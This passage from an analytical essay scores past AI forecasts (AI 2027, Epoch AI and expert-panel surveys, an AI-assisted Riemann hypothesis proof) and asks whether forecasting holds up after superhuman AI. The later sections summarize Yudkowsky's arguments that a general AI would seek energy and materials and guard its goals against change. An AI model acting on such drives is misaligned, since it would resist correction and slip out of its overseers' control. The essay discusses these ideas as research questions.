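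| Metaculus, November 2025 | Riemann hypothesis solved in 2059 | 34 years | November 2026 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI can do 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | 8 months | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

These are some of the clearest and most discussed forecasts, not a random sample, so the share that came close is weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are in general. The errors have no simple relation to lead time. The forecast for MATH, made ten months ahead, was far too low, while the one for FrontierMath, made a year ahead, was almost exact.

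Kokotajlo's 2021 account gave no probabilities, but *AI 2027 vs. Reality* credits it with predicting the boom in chatbots and models that reason in steps, which few people expected at the time.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged by category, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

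Outsiders have mostly been impressed. FutureSearch's forecasters studied the scenario's models in 2025 and expected slower progress. A year later, FutureSearch wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes a separate project that tracks each prediction, but the project isn't a fully independent check because it uses the scenario writers' own grades as one of its reference points.

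### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used the company's AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids, in September.

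Hardly any forecasters expected this so soon. A year earlier, the Metaculus page for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) showed a 38% chance that it would. On related questions, 61 forecasters expected the next solution in September 2031, and 21 expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. In June 2026, five months before the proof, Coinrithm, a website that lists prediction markets, showed a 41.9% chance that AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis before 2035. If that chance were spread evenly over the remaining years, it would be about 3% by late November.

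These groups were small, and some of their questions had conditions that the proof may not meet. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), for example, requires an AI to work without human help and a journal to publish the result. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the proof may not count. Even so, the forecast moved the wrong way, from a median date of December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026.

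The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was larger and more carefully chosen. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the experts gave AI a median 20.4% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and superforecasters gave it 20.5%. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the Clay Institute listed them. At that rate, the chance of solving at least one of the remaining six by the end of 2030 was about 19%. The panel's forecast for AI was therefore about what someone might have guessed for mathematicians working without it.

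The question's resolution rules may be part of the explanation. The Clay Institute won't consider a solution until two years after publication, and the panel's question depends on its decision. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, noticed this rule and gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The institute took about seven years to recognize the one earlier solution. If it is that slow again, the panel's 2030 question will resolve as "no" even though AI helped solve two of the problems in 2026. A high score would then reflect knowledge of the rules more than foresight about AI.

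Mayland gave a lot of weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A rival company solved one first, only a couple of months later than he had suggested. Hassabis had better information than most forecasters, but he also had reasons to sound optimistic, and one good forecast doesn't show that company leaders are reliable.

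Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis in 2012 as an example of something nobody could date. They distinguished "grind", progress from steady work and money, from insight, which arrives unpredictably. A proof seemed to need insight, and they thought the problem's age suggested that a solution wasn't close. As with other inventions, though, a forecaster could try to date a proof without foreseeing its ideas, by estimating how fast AI was improving at mathematics and when it might be good enough for the hardest problems. But nobody knew how good it would have to be. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis, although it had raised the proven share of cases that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said at the time that the problem was "no closer to being solved".

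### Extending trends and using judgment

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts were much more accurate, but even they did not beat trend extension. That result covers all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The no-change rule would have missed the large gains on all four of the tournament's AI benchmarks.

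Benchmark scores often jump, which makes their trends hard to extend. The best MATH score rose from 7% to 50% in mid-2022, when Google released its Minerva model. Before superforecasters in the tournament took account of Minerva, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24% within a month of the benchmark's release, when OpenAI announced o3. In Epoch AI's survey, people who answered before that announcement gave forecasts that were about 30% too low, while those who answered afterward gave forecasts that were about 10% too high. Both groups seem to have relied heavily on the latest score.

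Judgment can help when a forecaster breaks progress into its causes. In July 2022 Steinhardt listed likely sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better training, and estimated how many points each would add. The June 2023 score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. He forgot that larger models would also train on more data, but other omissions partly offset this mistake. He rated himself about equal to the Metaculus crowd and ahead of the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind, in that order. He based that ranking on two benchmarks, and the tournament had not asked about 2023, so he judged its forecasts for 2024 against newer ones from Metaculus.

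Trends in broad measures have been easier to extrapolate than scores on single tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on this index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the earlier trend and five points above the previous record. Five points is a little over four months of progress at the old rate. If the previous record was on the trend line, the new score was less than five points above the line, because the line had risen since then.

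An error of a few months is tiny compared with the 33-year error about the Riemann hypothesis. But nobody in 2025 could have used the index to work out which score would be enough to prove the hypothesis. As with the weather, the broad average was easier to forecast than the particular event, which people usually care about more.

Forecasts that extend a strong trend can be too low if the trend speeds up. Many respondents to Epoch AI's survey assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey also gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the real figure was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion.

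### Capabilities and effects

Epoch AI's survey is useful for comparing forecasts of what AI can do with forecasts of its effects, because the same people made both kinds at the same time. The last column of the table is the change they expected divided by the change that happened, so 1 is a perfect forecast. Starting scores include o3's results where it had set a record.

| Question for 2025 | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Expected ÷ actual change |
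|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.4 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 6.6 |

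The forecasts of the two effects, revenue and public concern, were worse than those of the benchmarks. About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, these ranges contained the answer 81% of the time for the benchmarks, very close to the intended 80%, but only 58% of the time for revenue and 73% for public concern. Companies earned far more than expected, and the public worried far less. With only two effects, this is modest evidence that effects are harder to forecast.

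Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up. Such ratings depend on both what a model can do and how a company chooses to describe it.

**Research speed.** *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This forecast got the lowest grade in the review of 2025, with progress at about 17% of the predicted pace. The forecasters explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. After they published the scenario, the research group METR ran an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. AI Futures Project now puts the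 speedup in late 2025 at about the level it first assumed for the start of that year. Researchers can't grade forecasts of research speed well until they can measure it, and surveys of programmers give very different results from experiments.

**Jobs.** Few forecasts about employment have been graded. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, which was wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scans, but hospitals still have trouble finding enough radiologists. Both examples suggest that people expect jobs to disappear too soon, but the examples are a biased sample because they are famous errors.

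The expert panel's forecasts should provide better evidence. Its median expert expects AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. But this measures AI use, not job losses.

**Politics.** In his 2021 account, Kokotajlo expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026. That has happened much less than he expected, and Second Thoughts quotes one of the *AI 2027* writers as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". The State of AI Report, an annual review, correctly predicted that opposition to data centers would become a US campaign issue, but gave itself only partial credit because it had also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a US government project to build human-level AI by 2027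 or 2028. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* still lists that forecast as open.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results AI achieved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test, and 2.3% to the Olympiad gold medal. The experts gave 21.4%, 25%, 43.5% and 8.6% respectively. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply skeptical about all new technology. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50.

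People who write scenarios about very fast AI progress have tended to err the other way, predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* was too fast overall. Aschenbrenner projected AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by 2026, but even a generous count in March 2026 came to about $60 billion. Epoch AI's respondents, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, were in between. Their forecasts were too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only very slightly on two of them.

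The direction of the error therefore depends on who is forecasting, partly because people who expect slow progress have less reason to write dramatic scenarios. Neither the tournament, where AI beat expectations, nor *AI 2027*, where it fell short, is enough on its own to show how AI forecasts err in general.

Forecasters can also be checked by how they revise their forecasts. Good forecasters should revise upward about as often as downward, because if they could predict the direction of their next revision, they should make it now. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's expectations of AI's impact rose between mid-2025 and spring 2026, more among superforecasters than among experts. In the same survey, the panel expected the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 hours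 of a person's work to about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours, more than four-fifths of the expected rise. But the *AI 2027* writers revised their forecasts in the opposite direction during 2025, toward later dates.

### When many forecasts count as one

The tournament's four AI results are evidence against the superforecasters, but not overwhelming evidence, because all four depended on progress in large language models. If the outcomes were independent, the joint chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. At the other extreme, if one cause decided all four, the joint chance would equal that of the least likely outcome, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters still look worse in that case.

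In Steinhardt's results, GPT-4, released in March 2023, set the record on MMLU, and a version of it with extra training set the record on MATH. Forecasters who didn't expect such a strong model by June 2023 would have been too low on both. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in its survey also rise and fall together, perhaps because they all reflect one general ability.

Forecasters who rely on the same sources can also make the same mistakes. At least one participant in the tournament cited Steinhardt's results from the previous year as a warning not to underestimate progress. When hundreds of people read the same few reports, their forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

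The yearly forecasts in the State of AI Report cover more subjects. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. But it grades its own forecasts, and the record has no baseline for comparison. It also describes forecasts that named the right trend but the wrong company, and others that came true after the one-year deadline. Such errors matter a lot to an investor but much less to someone who wants to know where the technology is going.

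### What forecasts a few years ahead can show

One-year forecasts of AI benchmark scores have shown some skill. For the four benchmarks in Epoch AI's survey that are reported as percentages, the median forecasts have a skill of about 0.88 compared with assuming no change. That baseline is easy to beat when scores are rising quickly, and extending each benchmark's trend would be a harder test. For public concern, the median forecast was more than five times as far off as assuming no change. By this measure, the horizon for that question was less than a year, but one question can't establish the horizon for public opinion in general.

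This evidence can't confirm or refute a twenty-year horizon, because nearly all the scored forecasts about AI look three years ahead or less. Older forecasts that looked further ahead mostly gave a single date with no probability. Bad short-range forecasts don't show that long-range ones are wrong, since someone could misjudge next year's AI benchmark scores and still be right that machines will eventually do most office work.

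Short-range accuracy is also hard to use for deciding whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who did best on the questions resolved so far had no distinctive view of the risk of human extinction by 2100. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later.

Researchers could still use the record to test whether foresight about AI is getting worse as AI improves. One-year forecasts don't show a steady decline in accuracy. They were poor for MATH in 2022, better in 2023 and good for most benchmarks in 2025, but the forecasters and the questions changed each time. The quick rise in task length and the proofs in mathematics suggest that 2026 was harder to foresee. To tell whether that is a trend, researchers would need to ask the same kinds of people similar questions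 every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on questions six to 24 months ahead that track how accurate each type of forecaster is.

The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, eight years after participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others are about how many people in rich countries are in the labor force and how much of the US economy comes from software. These will test forecasts of AI's effects over a longer period than any scored so far.

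## Whether the past record applies after superhuman AI

Even if the forecasts due in 2030 turn out to be accurate, someone who believes in a wall can answer that those forecasts described a world that people still ran. This is Vinge's best argument, and it applies to every forecast anyone has scored.

### Why the record might not carry over

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a version of this argument about technological progress in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He notes that all past progress came from "essentially constant human brain architectures", and compares extending past trends beyond such architectures to a mistake that the economist Robert Lucas described in 1976. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation, economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher.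 When the Fed accepted more inflation to cut unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relationship shifted.

Yudkowsky thinks Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, could shift in the same way, because its pace depends on the engineers. He imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They could do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds, so it would be odd to expect new chips to keep arriving every 18 months. They would still have to wait for experiments and factories, but probably not as long as human engineers do.

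The curve of forecasting skill against lead time has the same weakness, because it also comes from years when humans did most of the research. Other lessons from the record depend less on who does the research. For example, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident in 1967, which is still a reason to distrust people who are very confident about 2060.

### What might still hold

As some of Vinge's critics argued, superhuman AI would still face physical limits, scarce resources and competitors. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) uses ordinary economics to forecast such a world. In his model, wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labor's share of national income falls toward zero.

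The AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2026) argues in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that economists' models assume too much. They usually assume that a state enforces property rights, that competitors can be counted, and that people's preferences are fairly stable. But AI systems might copy and merge themselves, which would make competitors hard to count, or they might change what people want. Kulveit concedes that assuming little structural change mostly worked for earlier technologies.

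He also calculates that if an analysis rests on ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, it holds in only 0.6% of possible worlds. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the assumptions may be correlated and some conclusions can hold even if an assumption is false. Restrepo's wage forecast, for example, already allows for machines that can do human work if someone pays for the computing power. It is more vulnerable to politics, since a law reserving jobs for people could keep wages higher than forecast.

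The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that research would speed up enough to cause such a break. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, and cites an eighteen-fold drop in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014. If AI multiplied research effort by 18 overnight, and effort then stayed constant while ideas kept getting harder to find at the same rate, the next 43 years' worth of progress would take about 14 years. That would make long-range forecasts much harder, but not impossible.

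People have also expected unprecedented change before. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model in which world population, now about 8.3 billion, would become infinite by 2026. In 2005 Robin Hanson proposed collecting past predictions of events that people called unprecedented and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, answered that no such list exists and anyone compiling one would pick examples to suit their views. Researchers could reduce that bias by searching a fixed set of old magazines. But the count would measure only how often such predictions come true, not how well people foresee what follows the events.

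The disagreement is partly about which past cases count. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky accepts that past cases are a good guide when they closely resemble the new one. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they had before, so their history was a better guide than their plans. Hanson compares superhuman AI to farming and industry, which made growth much faster. Yudkowsky would compare it to the origin of life, and a third writer to failed prophecies of a new world. Each comparison gives a different forecast, and we can't tell from the record which is right.

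### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess is a small test of the unpredictability horizon because machines already play it better than people. Anyone who could predict all of a better player's moves could play them and be just as good. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends this argument into a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do. He accepts that people can still do better than random guessing, so the proof allows for considerable forecasting skill.

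But we can predict a result without being able to predict the moves that lead to it, as when a beginner plays a grandmaster. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses this point to explain what it means to call a player such as Garry Kasparov intelligent.

Chess ratings make it possible to measure this. Under the standard Elo system, and ignoring draws:

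chance that the stronger player wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))

| Rating gap | Chance that the stronger player wins | Skill compared with always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.27 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.67 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.96 |

The results of chess matches between people and machines were hardest to predict when the two were about equal. Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. Forecasts of the result improve as one player pulls ahead, whereas an unpredictability horizon would imply that they get worse.

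Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains how you can forecast a chess game's result well but its moves badly. It describes a program called RandomBlue that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would give to Deep Blue's possible moves. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably a good move whose purpose you missed if Deep Blue does. Someone could therefore be bad at forecasting an AI's methods and good at forecasting its results, so researchers should score the two separately.

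### When the goal and the rules are uncertain

Yudkowsky also gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict the destination only if he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city. The wider world differs from chess in that people often don't know the goal or the rules.

Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a novice knows a chess program won't knock over the board. A general AI has many more options, including some that depend on facts nobody has discovered. People in the 11th century would have understood cooling a house with river water, but not a sketch of an air conditioner. They could still have predicted that people with better technology would have cooler houses, because they understood the goal.

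An AI's goal may be unknown, or as vague as "make the world better". A forecaster who is 60% sure of an AI's goal, and 95% sure that the AI will achieve whatever goal it has, can be only 57% confident in that outcome. Yudkowsky partly answers this by arguing that most goals give an AI reasons to acquire energy and materials, and to keep its goals from changing. A forecaster could then predict that the AI will seek more energy without knowing its goal. This may be true of most possible goals but not of the ones developers choose, since they don't choose at random.

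Knowing the AIs' goals isn't enough to predict the outcome if several equally capable AIs want different things. The rating gap is then zero, so the chess argument can't be used to predict a winner. Chance also limits what any of them can achieve. In pinball, according to AI Impacts, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. No player, however intelligent, could predict at launch where the ball would be much later, though one who kept nudging it might still steer it.

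A forecaster can also be right about what an AI will do but wrong about the consequences. In 2013 Yudkowsky described a self-improving AI that might solve protein structure prediction and then build molecular machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020, but no such machines followed. This shows that solving the problem was not enough to produce the machines, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because AlphaFold was a narrow program and his scenario involved a general one.

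### Industrialization as a partial test

Hanson counts four earlier jumps to faster growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He says they came "with little warning", but only industry came late enough for people to have left written forecasts. By his figures, the farming population doubled every 860 years, while the modern economy doubles about every 15. Researchers can therefore use industrialization to test whether forecasting still works when growth speeds up greatly, but not whether it still works when minds themselves change.

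In 1696, the English statistician Gregory King made one usable forecast, that the population of England and Wales would grow from his estimate of 5.5 million to 11 million in about 2300. His slow growth rate still fit fairly well fifty years later, but the population passed 11 million in the 1810s, almost five centuries early.

The forecast seems to have worked until industrialization began. But its lead time had also grown from about 50 years to 120, and we can't tell from a single forecast whether industrialization or the longer lead time made it fail. Other early writings are even harder to score. In the 1660s the chemist Robert Boyle listed things he hoped science would achieve, including flight and longer lives, but gave no dates. Malthus and the economist David Ricardo still expected scarce farmland to hold back growth, even though they wrote after factories had begun to spread.

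Nobody seems to have collected enough dated forecasts from before industrialization to score. Researchers would need hundreds with the same lead time, some of which reached well into the industrial period and some of which didn't, such as fifty-year forecasts made in 1780 and in 1700. A language model trained on text from before 1750 could produce many forecasts, but it would have much less text to learn from than talkie, which is already weak.

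Countries that industrialized later left more records, but their forecasters had an easier task because they could study countries that had already industrialized. Japanese officials, for example, toured British factories in the 1870s and could see what changes might reach Japan. Forecasters of superhuman AI have no such example to study because no country has it yet.

### A test that can start now

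Asking forecasters similar questions every year, always about events one year away, would also show whether their forecasts become less accurate as AI does more of the research.

Each round should also include milestone questions, which look a fixed amount of progress ahead, such as what an AI system will cost to run once the best score on a broad index has risen by ten points. The main positions then expect different results:

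| Position | Skill one year ahead | Skill a fixed amount of progress ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fade, with change at a steady pace | Steady | Steady |
| Gradual fade, with change speeding up | Falls | Steady |
| Wall that makes forecasting harder as it approaches | Falls | Falls |
| Sudden wall | Steady until forecasts cross it | Steady until forecasts cross it |

Yudkowsky's chess argument also implies that when an AI's goal is clear, forecasts of its methods should get worse while forecasts of its results hold up or improve. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters both whether AI will prove a particular theorem within a year and which known technique the proof will use.

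The test needs many questions. Suppose one-year forecasts start with a skill of 0.5, as in the earlier example. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 0.25 between two years, researchers would need about 350 independent questions in each year. Detecting a fall to 0.4 would take about 2,500 in each year, and the 2022 tournament had 172. The test also has to run for many years, because forecasts on questions from the same year tend to fail together.

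Measuring forecasts against a "no change" baseline could hide a decline in their accuracy. Suppose a benchmark score rises 10 points in a year and forecasters miss by 5. Later it rises 40 points in a year and they miss by 15. Their error has tripled, but their skill relative to the baseline, measured by squared error, has risen from 0.75 to 0.86. Researchers should therefore also report the raw errors and compare the forecasts with an extrapolation of the past trend. Benchmarks near their maximum score cause the opposite problem, because forecasts can look accurate when the score has little room to move.

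Forecasters will also use AI, which could keep their skill steady even if the world becomes harder to predict. To detect this, researchers could give an unchanged forecasting program the latest news every year. If the program's forecasts got worse while those of people with current AI tools did not, better tools would probably be making up for a less predictable world. But the program's forecasts might also get worse because its training was out of date.

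AI's share of research is hard to measure too. Companies can count the code that AI writes, but that doesn't show how much of the progress is due to AI. Researchers should choose a measure before they see the forecasting results.

Comparing fields would help rule out other causes of a drop in forecasting skill. AI already does a lot of the work in mathematics and software, and much less in archaeology or road building. If forecasting skill fell in the first group but held steady in the second over the same years, a war or recession would be a less likely explanation. Differences in investment could still distort the comparison, because the fields that use AI most may also attract the most money, which would speed them up even if people did all the research.
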